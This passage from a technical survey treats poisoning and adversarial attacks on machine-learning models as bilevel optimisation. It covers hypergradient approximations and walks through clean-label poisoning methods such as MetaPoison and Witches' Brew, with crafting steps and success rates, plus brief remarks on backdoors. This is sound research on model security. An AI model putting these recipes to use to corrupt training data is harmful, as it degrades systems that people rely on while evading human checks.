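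Short stretches gave much better results. For a model with 152 million parameters, Lee and colleagues differentiated through 100 steps at four stages of training, and the correlations were between 0.86 and 0.99. When they extended the stretch to 400 steps on the smaller model, the correlation fell to $-0.08$. The longer stretches also used smaller batches, so length may not be the only cause.

Another of their results matters even more to attackers, who rarely know the victim's random seed. When the seed, batch size or optimiser changed, the influence rankings of individual blocks of training text had correlations of at most 0.09 between runs. These were ordinary blocks of text, and one crafted to do harm could behave differently. To avoid fitting the poison to a single run, Engstrom and colleagues train a new model at every outer step, from a new random start and on reshuffled data, so the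 poisoned images accumulate changes from many runs.

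## What can replace unrolling when it costs too much?

Unrolling follows the inner run step by step, so it needs more computation as the run gets longer, and its gradients may be useless over long runs. Some substitutes use only the final weights. Others replace the inner problem with an easier one, or treat it as a black box and measure how its output changes with $x$. Each method saves computation by assuming something about the inner process, and fails when that assumption is false.

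### Implicit differentiation

If the inner run has reached a minimum, the slope of $f$ with respect to the weights is zero there. When $x$ changes slightly, the minimum moves, and the slope is zero at its new position too. So for every $x$ near the current one,

$$\nabla_\theta f(\theta^*(x), x) = 0.$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $x$ gives

$$\nabla^2_{\theta\theta} f \,\frac{d\theta^*}{dx} + \nabla^2_{\theta x} f = 0.$$

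If the Hessian is invertible, the attacker can solve this for $d\theta^*/dx$ and put the result into the chain rule:

$$\frac{dF}{dx} = \nabla_x F - \nabla^2_{x\theta} f \,\big(\nabla^2_{\theta\theta} f\big)^{-1} \nabla_\theta F.$$

This formula doesn't use any earlier weights. Alesiani uses the same property to pair a gradient calculation with any existing solver, since the gradient doesn't have to propagate back through the solver's steps. For the same reason, an attacker doesn't need checkpoints or a record of the order of the data.

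The formula is wrong for a run that has not finished. In the two-step example from the last section, it gives 0.75 instead of 0.5625. The Hessian is 1 and the mixed derivative is $-1$, so the formula assumes that the weight moves by one unit for each unit of $x$, but two steps move it by only 0.75. The result is also wrong for a finished run, whose hypergradient is 1, because the formula combines the response of a finished run with the weights of an unfinished one. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) describes the same trade-off, in which memory use stays constant however many inner steps there are, but the gradient is that of the fixed point and not of the truncated run that the model executes.

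The formula also fails when $x$ affects the result only through the path the inner run takes, for example when $x$ is the starting point of another attack. The mixed derivative is then zero, so the formula, taken literally, gives a gradient of zero. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Gao, 2026) nevertheless uses an implicit gradient instead of unrolling to tune a starting point.

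### Solving the linear system

For a large network, the Hessian $H = \nabla^2_{\theta\theta} f$ is too large to invert directly. But the attacker needs only the vector $v = H^{-1}b$, where $b = \nabla_\theta F$, and can find it by solving $Hv = b$ with Hessian-vector products.

The usual way to solve $Hv = b$ is conjugate gradient. Solving this equation is the same as minimising $\frac12 v^\top H v - b^\top v$, because the gradient of that function is $Hv - b$. The attacker starts at $v = 0$, moves along $b$ to the lowest point in that direction, and computes the remaining error $b - Hv$. The next direction is this error plus a correction that preserves earlier progress. Each iteration takes one Hessian-vector product, and the method stores only a few vectors.

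In exact arithmetic, conjugate gradient needs at most one iteration per weight to reach the solution. Attackers can run only a few, and stopping early leaves the largest error when the curvature differs greatly between directions. For example, suppose $H$ has curvature 1 along one weight and 100 along another, and $b = (1, 1)$. The solution to $Hx = b$ is $(1, 0.01)$. After one iteration, the estimate is about $(0.02, 0.02)$, so the first entry is about fifty times too small. The second iteration gives the exact solution.

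An alternative is the Neumann series,

$$H^{-1}b = \eta\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(I - \eta H)^k\, b,$$

which converges if the step size $\eta$ is small enough and all curvatures are positive. Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026), in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*, give a derivation that connects this series to unrolling. If the inner run starts at the minimum and stays there, the Hessian is the same at every step, and the unrolled derivative adds up to the series. Cutting the series short therefore amounts to truncated unrolling with the Hessian frozen at the final weights. In the two-step example the Hessian never changes, so two terms with $\eta = 0.5$ replace the inverse by $0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75$ and give 0.5625, the correct answer for two steps. Keeping a single term ignores curvature altogether.

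Neural networks add a further difficulty because their loss is almost flat in many directions. In a direction with curvature 0.0001, the inverse multiplies the component of $b$ by 10,000, so a tiny error in $b$ can dominate the result. The standard remedy is damping, which replaces $H$ with $H + \rho I$ for a small positive $\rho$. With $\rho = 0.01$, the multiplier in that flat direction falls to 99, while in a direction with curvature 1 it only drops from 1 to 0.99. Negative curvature can make conjugate gradient fail, and a large enough $\rho$ removes it too.

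Damping introduces a bias similar to that of an unfinished run. Gradient descent barely moves along flat directions, so after $K$ steps of size $\alpha$ the unrolled derivative has a multiplier of about $\alpha K$ there, rather than 10,000. In the two-step example, $\rho = 1/3$ reduces the multiplier from 1 to 0.75 and gives exactly 0.5625. However, no single $\rho$ matches unrolling in every direction of a real network, and an attacker could confirm the best choice only by unrolling.

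### Inverting the curvature layer by layer

Liao and colleagues avoid the iterations by using a matrix that is easy to invert. Their method relies on Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC), which other researchers developed in 2015 to speed up training. It makes three approximations:

1. It replaces the Hessian with the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, which leaves out the curvature of the network's own outputs and therefore never has negative curvature.
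2. It treats each layer separately, as if a change to one layer's weights had no effect on the gradients of another.
3. Within a layer, it replaces an average of products with a product of averages.

The last approximation needs some notation. Let a layer receive inputs $a$, and let $g$ be a gradient at the layer's output. The layer's block of the curvature matrix is the average over the data of the Kronecker product $gg^\top \otimes aa^\top$, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. KFAC uses $B \otimes A$ instead, where $B$ is the average of $gg^\top$ and $A$ is the average of $aa^\top$. If $V$ is the layer's part of $\nabla_\theta F$, arranged in the shape of its weight matrix, then the inverse acts on it as

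$$V \;\mapsto\; B^{-1} V A^{-1}.$$

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the Hessian has $10^{12}$ entries, while the factors $A$ and $B$ have a million each. Damping applies to the two factors separately. An attacker can also reuse the factors for several outer steps. When Liao and colleagues recomputed them only every tenth step in a data-cleaning task, the time per step fell from 0.69 to 0.26 seconds, but the best test loss rose from 1.24 to 1.35.

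To compare the solvers, they fitted linear regressions to 100 data points and measured the relative error of each approximate inverse. With 10 weights, ten iterations of conjugate gradient had an error of about 0.0006, below KFAC's 0.0076. With 500 weights, the error rose to 0.078 for conjugate gradient and 0.14 for a 50-term Neumann series, while KFAC's did not change. The comparison shows how quickly a fixed number of iterations becomes too few as the number of weights grows, but it favours KFAC, whose formula is exact for linear regression.

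The neglected interactions matter in deep networks. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) used a refined version of KFAC to predict how individual training examples affect a model. The predictions were worse for convolutional networks than for simple fully connected ones. Adding an iterative correction improved the predictions, especially for the image classifier ResNet-9.

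Liao and colleagues tested KFAC on the adversarial problem of making "unlearnable" examples, which are training images with small perturbations that cause any model trained on them to do badly on clean images. Someone might publish photographs in this form to stop others from training on them. A generator network perturbed the CIFAR-10 training images, and a small convolutional network was the victim model in the inner problem. The researchers then trained a ResNet-18, a larger network not used to craft the perturbations, on the perturbed images.

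The ResNet-18 reached 92.4% accuracy when trained on clean data. Perturbations made with conjugate gradient lowered this to 78.2% and took 11.5 hours to make. Those made with KFAC lowered it to 42.3% in 3.8 hours, while those made with a truncated Neumann series lowered it only to 84.9% in 6.7 hours. The quality of the inverse therefore made a large difference, but a simpler attack, error minimisation, was more effective than all the bilevel methods. It perturbs images to make their training loss small, so that a model has little left to learn from them, and it lowered accuracy to 32.7% in under half an hour. The bilevel attacks also needed a perturbation budget of 25/255, about three times the usual 8/255, because most of them had little effect below it.

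KFAC did better in a poisoning test in which crafted examples made up 3% of the data. An existing attack that used the Hessian lowered a small convolutional network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.0 points and took 21.5 hours. With KFAC in place of the Hessian, the attack lowered accuracy by 3.4 points and took 6.2 hours.

### Giving the inner problem a closed-form solution

Another way to avoid a long inner run is to choose an inner problem that can be solved in one step. The best-known example comes from adversarial training, where the defender has to run the inner attack at every training step. Fast-AT (2020) reduced the computation by using a single PGD step, but with large perturbation budgets it was prone to "catastrophic overfitting", in which robustness suddenly collapses during training.

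Zhang and colleagues showed in 2021 that Fast-AT can be read as a bilevel method whose inner problem is linear apart from a penalty on distance. Its attack uses only the signs of the slopes. A sign stays constant under small changes to the weights, so the indirect term of the hypergradient is zero almost everywhere. Their own method, Fast-BAT, keeps the sizes of the slopes. If $\ell$ is the loss that the attacker minimises and $z$ is a perturbation near which the method approximates it, the inner problem is

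$$\delta^*(\theta) = \arg\min_{\delta \in S}\; (\delta - z)^\top \nabla_\delta \ell(\theta, z) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\delta - z\|^2,$$

and its solution is a single projected step, $\Pi_S\big(z - \tfrac1\lambda \nabla_\delta \ell(\theta, z)\big)$.

The stationarity condition behind implicit differentiation need not hold for a perturbation on the edge of the budget. Fast-BAT handles this pixel by pixel. Suppose the budget allows changes of up to 8. If the unprojected step would change a pixel by 5, the pixel is free, and a small change in the weights moves it. If the step would change the pixel by 12, projection holds it at 8, and a small change in the weights has no effect. Zhang and colleagues derive this rule from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which extend the zero-slope condition to constrained problems. They also assume that the loss has no curvature with respect to the pixels, on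 the grounds that networks with rectified linear units are close to piecewise linear in their inputs. The Hessian is then $\lambda I$, whose inverse is trivial, and

$$\left(\frac{d\delta^*}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top} = -\frac1\lambda\, \nabla^2_{\theta\delta}\,\ell \; D,$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with 1 for each free pixel and 0 for each pixel at its limit. If every pixel is at its limit, the indirect term vanishes and the update becomes ordinary adversarial training.

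Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with 50-step PGD from ten random starts. Fast-AT-GA in the table below is Fast-AT with a penalty that discourages catastrophic overfitting.

| Training method | Clean accuracy, budget 8/255 | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Clean accuracy, 16/255 | Robust accuracy, 16/255 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
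| Fast-AT | 82.4% | 45.5% | 44.2% | 21.8% | 23.1 |
| Fast-AT-GA | 79.7% | 47.3% | 58.3% | 26.0% | 75.3 |
| Fast-BAT | 80.0% | 48.8% | 68.2% | 27.7% | 61.4 |

Only part of the gain over Fast-AT comes from the indirect term. Fast-BAT takes one attack step to find $z$ and another to solve the inner problem, so adversarial training with two PGD steps is a closer comparison. At 16/255, two-step PGD training had a clean accuracy of 68.0%, almost the same as Fast-BAT's, and a robust accuracy of 24.3%, which was 3.4 points lower than Fast-BAT's. At 8/255, its robust accuracy was 4.2 points lower.

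### Penalising a gap in inner optimality

Penalty methods drop the nesting and let the attacker choose the victim's weights as well as $x$, but charge for any choice that the victim would not make. Let $V(x)$ be the lowest inner loss that any weights achieve, which researchers call the value function. The gap $f(\theta, x) - V(x)$ is zero if $\theta$ solves the inner problem and positive otherwise. The attacker solves

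$$\max_{x,\,\theta}\; F(x, \theta) - c\,\big[f(\theta, x) - V(x)\big]$$

for some large penalty weight $c$. By Danskin's theorem, the slope of $V$ is the slope of $f$ at the inner solution $\theta^*$, with $\theta^*$ held fixed. If $\theta_c$ denotes the weights that maximise the penalised objective for the current $x$, the gradient for $x$ is

$$\nabla_x F(x, \theta_c) - c\,\big[\nabla_x f(\theta_c, x) - \nabla_x f(\theta^*, x)\big].$$

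Every term is a first derivative. The attacker has to solve two inner problems, one for the victim's weights $\theta^*$ and one for weights pulled slightly towards the attacker's goal.

In the example with $f = \frac12(\theta - x)^2$ and $F = \frac12\theta^2$, the penalised weight $\theta_c$ and the gradient both equal $cx/(c-1)$. At $x = 1$ this is 1.11 for $c = 10$ and 1.01 for $c = 100$, compared with the correct value of 1 for a finished run. The values agree closely because, for large $c$, the attacker's objective shifts the weights by about $\frac1c H^{-1}\nabla_\theta F$, so the difference between the two gradients, multiplied by $c$, approximates the second-derivative term of the implicit formula. The optimiser finds the inverse-Hessian product without computing a Hessian. Like the implicit formula, the method therefore assumes that the victim finishes training.

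If $c$ is too small, the attacker optimises against weights that the victim will never reach, and in this example the problem has no solution when $c$ is 1 or less. If $c$ is too large, the penalty dominates the objective, and multiplying by $c$ turns small errors in the two inner solutions into large ones.

For a neural network, the attacker cannot compute $V(x)$ either, because that requires the global minimum. A regularised gap compares the current solution only with nearby alternatives, by subtracting a penalty on their distance. A gap of zero then guarantees only that the solution is a stationary point. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (Liu, Guo and Gao, 2026) uses such a gap to tune an attack's starting point. The method estimates the best alternative with one gradient step and assumes that the final perturbation changes by the same amount as the starting point,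 so it does not compute the sensitivity that unrolling would.

In the test on unlearnable examples, BOME, a penalty method from 2022, lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy to 48.1% in 2.2 hours. Its attack was weaker but faster than KFAC's, and both much stronger and much faster than conjugate gradient's. BOME needed a smaller batch size than the other methods to have much effect. In the poisoning test on CIFAR-10, it took about as long as KFAC but did less damage, 2.2 points compared with 3.4.

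### Matching gradients

An attacker who poisons training data does not have to compute how the final weights respond to it. Gradient descent changes the weights only through gradients, so it may be enough to control their direction. Let $L_{\text{adv}}$ be the loss that the attacker wants the victim to reduce, for example the loss on a chosen image with a wrong label. If the victim takes a step of size $\alpha$ against the training gradient $g$, this loss changes by approximately

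$$-\alpha\, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)^\top g.$$

When the two gradients point in similar directions, the change is negative, and a victim who is only trying to fit the training data also serves the attacker. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, turned this into an objective for $P$ poisoned images $x_i + \Delta_i$ with labels $y_i$:

$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta) = 1 - \frac{\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)^\top\, g_P}{\|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)\|\,\|g_P\|}, \qquad g_P = \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_i + \Delta_i, y_i).$$

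The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so $\mathcal{B}$ is 0 when they align perfectly and 2 when they point in opposite directions. The attacker trains one clean model, keeps its weights $\theta$ fixed, and changes the perturbations to lower $\mathcal{B}$, projecting them back into the budget after each step. This requires no inner training run or matrix inverse. It still requires differentiating a gradient with respect to the pixels, but only once per step and only over the poisoned images. Geiping and colleagues report that crafting takes about as much computation as one epoch of training, compared with nearly 8,900 epochs for an earlier attack that unrolled a few steps on each of 24 models.

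A low $\mathcal{B}$ at one set of weights does not guarantee success, because the argument applies to a single step. For the attack to work throughout training, the gradients must stay aligned at all the weights the victim passes through, most of which the attacker never sees. The victim's gradient also includes a contribution from the clean data, which may point in the opposite direction. Alignment must also be strong relative to the step size, because the approximation above ignores curvature and a long step can overshoot.

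The cosine also ignores the size of the gradients. Geiping and colleagues chose it because gradient magnitudes vary so much over training that matching them everywhere is infeasible. But in the one-weight example, an attacker who wants to raise $\theta$ from 0.75 gets perfect alignment from any $x$ above 0.75, although $x = 10$ would raise it far more than $x = 0.8$. For small and thin networks, they found that minimising the squared distance between the gradients made a stronger attack.

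### Working without inner derivatives

Sometimes the attacker can run the inner process but cannot differentiate it, perhaps because it is someone else's software. The simplest approach treats the whole outer objective as a function $\Phi(x) = F(x, \theta(x))$ and estimates its slope from two values. The attacker draws a random direction $u$, runs the inner process at two nearby points, and computes

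$$\hat g = \frac{\Phi(x + \mu u) - \Phi(x - \mu u)}{2\mu}\, u$$

for a small $\mu$. In the two-step example $\Phi(x) = 0.28125\,x^2$, and with $\mu = 0.1$ and $u = 1$ the estimate is $0.5625$. Unlike the implicit formula, the two-point estimate gives the gradient of the run that actually took place, whether or not it had finished.

This method is inefficient in high dimensions because each pair of runs measures the slope in only one direction. If $u$ has independent standard normal entries, the estimates average out to the true gradient for small $\mu$, but a single estimate is mostly noise. For one CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values, the squared length of $\hat g$ is on average about 3,000 times that of the true gradient. An attacker would need thousands of pairs for an accurate estimate, and if the inner process is training, each pair requires training two models. Both runs in a pair also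 have to use the same random seed, because otherwise the difference between seeds, divided by the tiny $2\mu$, can obscure the effect of $x$.

When the inner problem is a discrete choice, such as a shortest route, small changes to its inputs usually do not change the solution, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. For problems with linear costs, Alesiani gets a useful substitute for the gradient from one extra call to the solver. The method shifts the costs in a direction set by the gradient of the outer loss, by enough to change the solution, and uses the difference between the two solutions as the gradient estimate.

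Qiu, Khanduri and Liu (2026), in *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization*, proposed a method called LeGo-BiO for a case in between. The inner objective and procedure are hidden, but the outer party can see the inner solution $\bar\theta(x)$ that comes back and can differentiate $F$. Finite differences are then necessary only for the missing part of the chain rule. For coordinate $j$ of $x$, the method changes that coordinate alone by an amount $s$ and computes

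$$\left[\frac{dF}{dx}\right]_j \approx \big[\nabla_x F\big]_j + \left(\frac{\bar\theta(x + s e_j) - \bar\theta(x)}{s}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\theta F,$$

where $e_j$ is 1 in position $j$ and 0 elsewhere. The spacing $s$ comes from the most recent outer step. In the two-step example, if $x$ has just moved from 0.9 to 1, the response changes by 0.75 per unit and the formula gives exactly 0.5625. Taking the difference of $\Phi$ between the same two points gives 0.534, because $\Phi$ is curved. Both approaches take the same number of inner runs, so LeGo-BiO's gain is in accuracy. In exchange it has to see the whole inner solution. An attacker who can only query a victim's loss, and never sees its weights, can use two-point estimates but not LeGo-BiO.

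Qiu and colleagues prove that the average squared hypergradient falls in proportion to $1/T$ over $T$ sweeps through the coordinates if the errors in the inner solutions shrink geometrically. If those errors stay at a fixed size $\delta$, the guaranteed bound never falls below a term proportional to $d\delta^2$, where $d$ is the number of outer coordinates. The proof requires the inner problem to have a unique solution that varies smoothly with $x$, but the problem need not be strongly convex. An attack that uses the standard sign steps of PGD violates the smoothness condition because its output stays constant under small changes to the model and then jumps.

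They nevertheless tested LeGo-BiO on adversarial training, with PGD as the hidden inner process and a budget of 10/255. The resulting CIFAR-10 classifier reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 39.1% robust accuracy. Fast-BAT, which uses the attacker's objective, reached 76.0% clean and 39.8% robust accuracy, and Fast-AT reached 73.3% and 32.6%. This is weaker evidence for LeGo-BiO than it looks, because attacker and defender share the same loss in this test. By Danskin's theorem, the indirect term that LeGo-BiO estimates would then be zero if the attack were exact. Poisoning and similar attacks would be a harder test because they depend entirely on that term.

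The number of runs is a more basic limit. A full sweep takes $d + 1$ calls to the inner process, and the classifier in this test has 11.2 million weights. Qiu and colleagues recommend the full method for outer problems of moderate dimension. For larger ones they suggest sampling a few coordinates at a time, though that variant would need a separate analysis. Their experiment on fine-tuning a billion-parameter language model suits the method much better, because the outer variable has only two numbers, the weights given to two groups of training data. A sweep therefore takes three fine-tuning runs. LeGo-BiO reached a training loss similar to that of methods with full access to the inner objective.

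The table compares the substitutes. Memory is what each needs beyond an ordinary inner run.

| Method | Main assumption | Memory | Bias or error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit differentiation with conjugate gradient | The inner run has reached a minimum with an invertible Hessian | A few vectors the size of the weights, plus one Hessian-vector product | Wrong for unfinished runs; damping and early stopping add error |
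| Implicit differentiation with KFAC | As above, and layers do not interact | Two small matrices per layer | Fixed error from the approximation, with no iterations to cut short |
| Closed-form inner step (Fast-BAT) | One linearised step describes the inner attack | One mixed second-derivative product | Ignores curvature and later attack steps; zero for pixels at their limit |
| Gap penalty | The attacker can solve the inner problem, at least locally | A second copy of the inner variable | Shrinks as the penalty weight grows, but so does stability |
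| Gradient matching | Gradients aligned at one set of weights stay aligned during training | One trained model and a differentiable gradient over the poisoned images | Optimises a different objective, with no bound on the distance from the hypergradient |
| Two-point estimates | The attacker can rerun the inner process with the same randomness | Almost none | Little bias for small $\mu$, but noise that grows with the dimension of $x$ |
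| LeGo-BiO | The inner solution is visible and varies smoothly with $x$ | A second copy of the inner solution | Small for accurate inner solutions; needs $d + 1$ inner runs per sweep |

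## How are training examples crafted to corrupt the model that learns from them?

In data poisoning, the inner process is a whole training run. The attacker supplies some of the training examples, and the victim trains on them together with many clean ones, which corrupts the finished model. Attackers first solved this problem for simple models, where implicit differentiation shows how the weights respond to changes in the poisoned examples. The first successful clean-label attacks on deep networks trained from scratch came in 2020 and used only a small part of the training run at a time. A 2025 attack returned to differentiating through the whole run.

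### General damage and targeted failure

Let the training set contain $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$, and let the attacker alter the first $P$ of them by adding perturbations $\Delta_i$. The victim's training is the inner problem:

$$\theta^*(\Delta) \in \arg\min_\theta \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta, x_i + \Delta_i, y_i), \qquad \Delta_i = 0 \text{ for } i > P.$$

The outer problem depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants general damage maximises the average loss of $\theta^*(\Delta)$ on a validation set of clean examples. An attacker who wants the model to fail on one input $x_t$ chooses a wrong label $y_{\text{adv}}$ for it and solves

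$$\min_{\Delta}\; L\big(\theta^*(\Delta), x_t, y_{\text{adv}}\big).$$

Some attackers have goals in between. Muñoz-González and colleagues consider an attacker who wants a model to classify every handwritten 8 as a 3. The attacker minimises the model's loss on a set of 8s labelled 3.

Measuring accuracy on held-out data can reveal general damage to a model, but a targeted attack barely changes that accuracy. Geiping and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants a security system that classifies luggage images to pass one particular suitcase as safe. Adding a photograph of the suitcase labelled "safe" to the training data would probably work, but a person checking the data would see the wrong label. The attacker therefore slightly changes other images, which still match their labels and pass the check. Researchers call such poisons clean-label, and the perturbation budget keeps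 their labels believable.

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a 2026 survey, applies the same bilevel formulation to backdoors, which make a model behave as the attacker chooses but still perform normally on clean data. A backdoor usually responds to a trigger, such as a small patch, that the attacker must add to the input when the model is in use, whereas targeted poisoning requires no access to that input.

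### Exact solutions for simple models

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, formulated the problem generally for models with a convex training objective. Their attacker minimises the distance between the trained model and the model the attacker wants, plus an effort term that measures how much the data have changed. Because the inner problem is convex, its optimality conditions identify the model that the victim will reach, and implicit differentiation gives the gradient of the attacker's objective.

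Their simplest example has an answer on paper. The data are the number of days that Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen in each year from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted by least squares falls by about 0.1 days per year, and the attacker wants to hide this warming trend by changing the day counts $y_i$. The fitted slope is

$$\frac{\sum_i (t_i - 1950)\, y_i}{\sum_i (t_i - 1950)^2},$$

where $t_i$ is the year and the denominator is 85,850. If effort is the sum of the squared changes, the cheapest attack adds $0.1\,(t_i - 1950)$ days to each year. No count then moves by more than 5 days. If effort is the sum of the absolute changes, the cheapest attack changes only the year 2000, where one day has the most influence on the slope, and adds about 172 days to it. Both attacks make the line flat, but anyone who looked at the data would notice the second.

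Mei and Zhu also attacked two classifiers. They altered the measurements in a dataset of 1,600 wines so that only alcohol content appeared relevant to quality in the resulting support vector machine. The attack took an effort of 370, compared with 515 for a simple rule that moved each wine separately. They also altered a set of 4,601 emails so that a logistic regression spam filter ignored the word "credit". This took an effort of 232, compared with 390 for deleting the word from the data.

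These attackers had large advantages because they knew the learning algorithm and, in the two classification attacks, could edit every training example. The method also needs continuous features, so it can't choose which class labels to flip. More recent work on exact solutions is still small in scale. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) tests its solver by poisoning a regression model with 100 training points.

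### The first attempt on deep networks

In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues replaced implicit differentiation with back-gradient descent to attack neural networks. Their attack optimises one poisoned example at a time, starting from a mislabelled copy of a training example, so it is not clean-label.

Poisoning attacks worked well against small models. With 100 training emails and control of about 15% of the data, the attacker raised the error of two linear spam filters to as much as 30%, and the error of a neural network with ten hidden units to 25%. On handwritten digits, poisoning less than 6% of the training data almost doubled the error of logistic regression. When the attacker wanted 8s to be classified as 3s, poisoning less than 4% of the data raised the error on 8s from about 20% to 50%.

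Muñoz-González and colleagues found that poisoning had little effect on a deep network. They added 10 poisoned images to 1,000 training images of the digits 1, 5 and 6, and the error of a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters rose only slightly. The same number of poisoned images raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%. The researchers suggested that deep networks might be more resilient, but noted that this was a simple case with a very small share of poisoned data.

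*Poison Frogs*, a 2018 attack, avoided the bilevel problem by altering training images until the network's last hidden layer represents them almost the same way as the target. A network fine-tuned on those images then tends to give the target their label. This feature collision depends on layers that stay nearly fixed, so it is less suited to a victim who trains from scratch, without the learned weights used to produce the collision.

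### MetaPoison: short look-aheads from many stages

Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, returned to the bilevel problem with a much shorter unrolling. (This is not the Huang of *Unlearn and Burn*.) Their attacker never simulates the effect of a poison on a complete run. Instead, the attacker looks for poisons that push the weights in a useful direction from wherever training happens to be. The algorithm works as follows:

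1. Train 24 surrogate models for different lengths of time, so that they are spread over the first 24 epochs. An epoch is one pass through the training data.
2. Copy each surrogate's weights and train the copy for two steps on data that include the current poisons.
3. Compute each copy's loss on the target image with the wrong label, and average the 24 losses.
4. Backpropagate through the two steps to the pixels of the poisons, update the poisons, and project them back into the budget.
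5. Train the original surrogates for one more epoch on clean data. When a surrogate passes the end of the range, replace it with a newly initialised network.
6. Return to step 2, for 60 rounds in all.

The two look-ahead steps use small batches, so the attacker repeats them until every training image has appeared once and every poison has received a gradient.

The different stages matter because a victim network trains on each poison again in every epoch, with different weights each time. Poisons crafted with a single surrogate fitted that network at that epoch and failed to steer others. Success rose as Huang and colleagues added surrogates, and levelled off at around 24. Replacing old surrogates with new ones raised average success over 100 victims from 51% to 60%. The length of the look-ahead mattered less. One step was too few, two to nine gave about the same success, and twelve was slightly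 better.

An attacker who looks two training steps ahead while crafting poisons never sees the attack succeed. During crafting, the loss on the target fell from about 9 to about 4 and then levelled off, whereas the target changes class only when this loss drops below zero. The effect of two steps is too small to change the prediction, but it builds up over the victim model's many training steps. The poisons kept getting stronger up to 200 rounds of crafting, even after the loss had levelled off, so an attacker can't judge them from that loss alone.

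Huang and colleagues ran their main experiments on CIFAR-10, poisoning 500 of its 50,000 training images (1%). They limited the changes to 8/255 per pixel plus a small shift in colour. For each pair of classes, they attacked ten target images and trained six victim models from scratch per target. They counted an attack as successful only if the victim model gave the target the attacker's chosen label. Success rates ranged from 40% to 90% across the network architectures and class pairs. A ResNet-20 classified the target birds as dogs 72% of the time, and its accuracy on other images hardly changed. Feature collision had a success rate of 0% in the same setting. When the victim model was a trained network that was only fine-tuned on the poisoned data, about 25 poisons (0.05%) were enough for 100% success.

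Since the outer objective can be any differentiable loss, the attacker can also pursue goals that feature collision can't achieve. In one test, the attacker altered images from the target's own class to push the target out of it. A person might do this by submitting altered photographs of themselves to a face-recognition system. With 10% of the data poisoned, victim models misclassified the target in 100% of trials for birds and 95% for aeroplanes.

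### Witches' Brew: matching gradients at larger scale

MetaPoison needed too much compute for datasets much larger than CIFAR-10. Witches' Brew replaces the look-ahead with gradient matching. Geiping and colleagues measured gradient alignment during the victim's training to see whether gradients aligned at one set of weights stay aligned at others. In a clean run, the alignment was positive at first and then turned negative, so ordinary training was moving the model away from the wrong label. In a poisoned run, it stayed positive throughout. This is direct evidence that alignment can carry over to other weights, although their convergence argument assumes this without proving it.

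On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned and a budget of 16/255, Witches' Brew succeeded against a ResNet-18 in 90% of trials, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison. The gap may partly reflect tuning, since MetaPoison's settings were chosen for a budget of 8/255 and an additional colour change. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images, Geiping and colleagues poisoned 0.05% of the data with a budget of 8/255 and reached 80% success against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. The ImageNet figure is less precise because it comes from only ten targets with one victim each.

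The attack succeeds less often when the same poisons must work on several targets. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the success rate was 90% for one target, 65% for two and 36% for four. The poisons must match a different gradient for each target, and the random targets in this test had little in common for them to exploit.

### Metagradient descent: damage to the whole test set

Raising a model's overall error is especially hard because the attacker has to affect predictions on thousands of unknown images while the clean training data counteract the attack. MetaPoison raised overall error by only a few percentage points. In 2025, Engstrom and colleagues raised it much more by using REPLAY to differentiate through complete training runs.

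In Engstrom and colleagues' experiment, the attacker controlled 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images (2.5%) and used a separate set of 10,000 images to measure the damage. At each outer step, the attacker trained a model for 12 epochs, computed the hypergradient of its loss on a batch from the separate set, and adjusted the poisoned images to increase that loss. Test accuracy fell from 92% to 78%. The strongest earlier attack, Gradient Cancelling, lowered it by less than one percentage point under the same conditions. Its developers had reported a larger drop, which Engstrom and colleagues attribute to poisoned images with pixel values that no real image can have.

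Gradient Cancelling first finds weights that perform badly and then crafts poisons that bring the training gradient to zero at those weights. But a zero gradient doesn't guarantee that training will reach them. Differentiating through the training run addresses this problem because it computes the attacker's gradient using the weights that training actually produces.

A longer look-ahead also accounts for how a poison's effect on the model changes after the poison has left the batch. For example, suppose training multiplies a disturbance by 0.9 per step in one direction and by 0.999 in another. After two steps, a poison that pushes the model by 2 units in the first direction looks better than one that pushes it by 1 unit in the second, with 1.62 units left against 0.998. After 100 steps, the first push has shrunk to about 0.00005 units and the second is still about 0.9, so an attacker who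 looked only two steps ahead would choose the wrong poison. In targeted attacks, repetition can make up for some of this loss because the victim model trains on the poisons again in every epoch.

Huang and colleagues favoured short look-aheads, arguing that an exact gradient for one run overfits to that run's starting weights and batch order. Engstrom and colleagues reduce this risk by training from a new random start at every outer step. The two attacks aren't directly comparable, because MetaPoison keeps every label correct and every change small, while the metagradient attacker may replace the pixels entirely and change the labels. The 14-point drop is therefore weak evidence of how much damage clean-label poisons could do.

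### Do the poisons survive a different training run?

All these attacks may fail in practice because the attacker fits the poisons to a simulated training run, and the real one will differ. Early evidence supported this concern. The digit poisons that Muñoz-González and colleagues crafted against logistic regression had no effect on the convolutional network, and those crafted against the convolutional network harmed logistic regression no more than random label changes did. Poisons did transfer well between the two linear spam filters, which are similar models.

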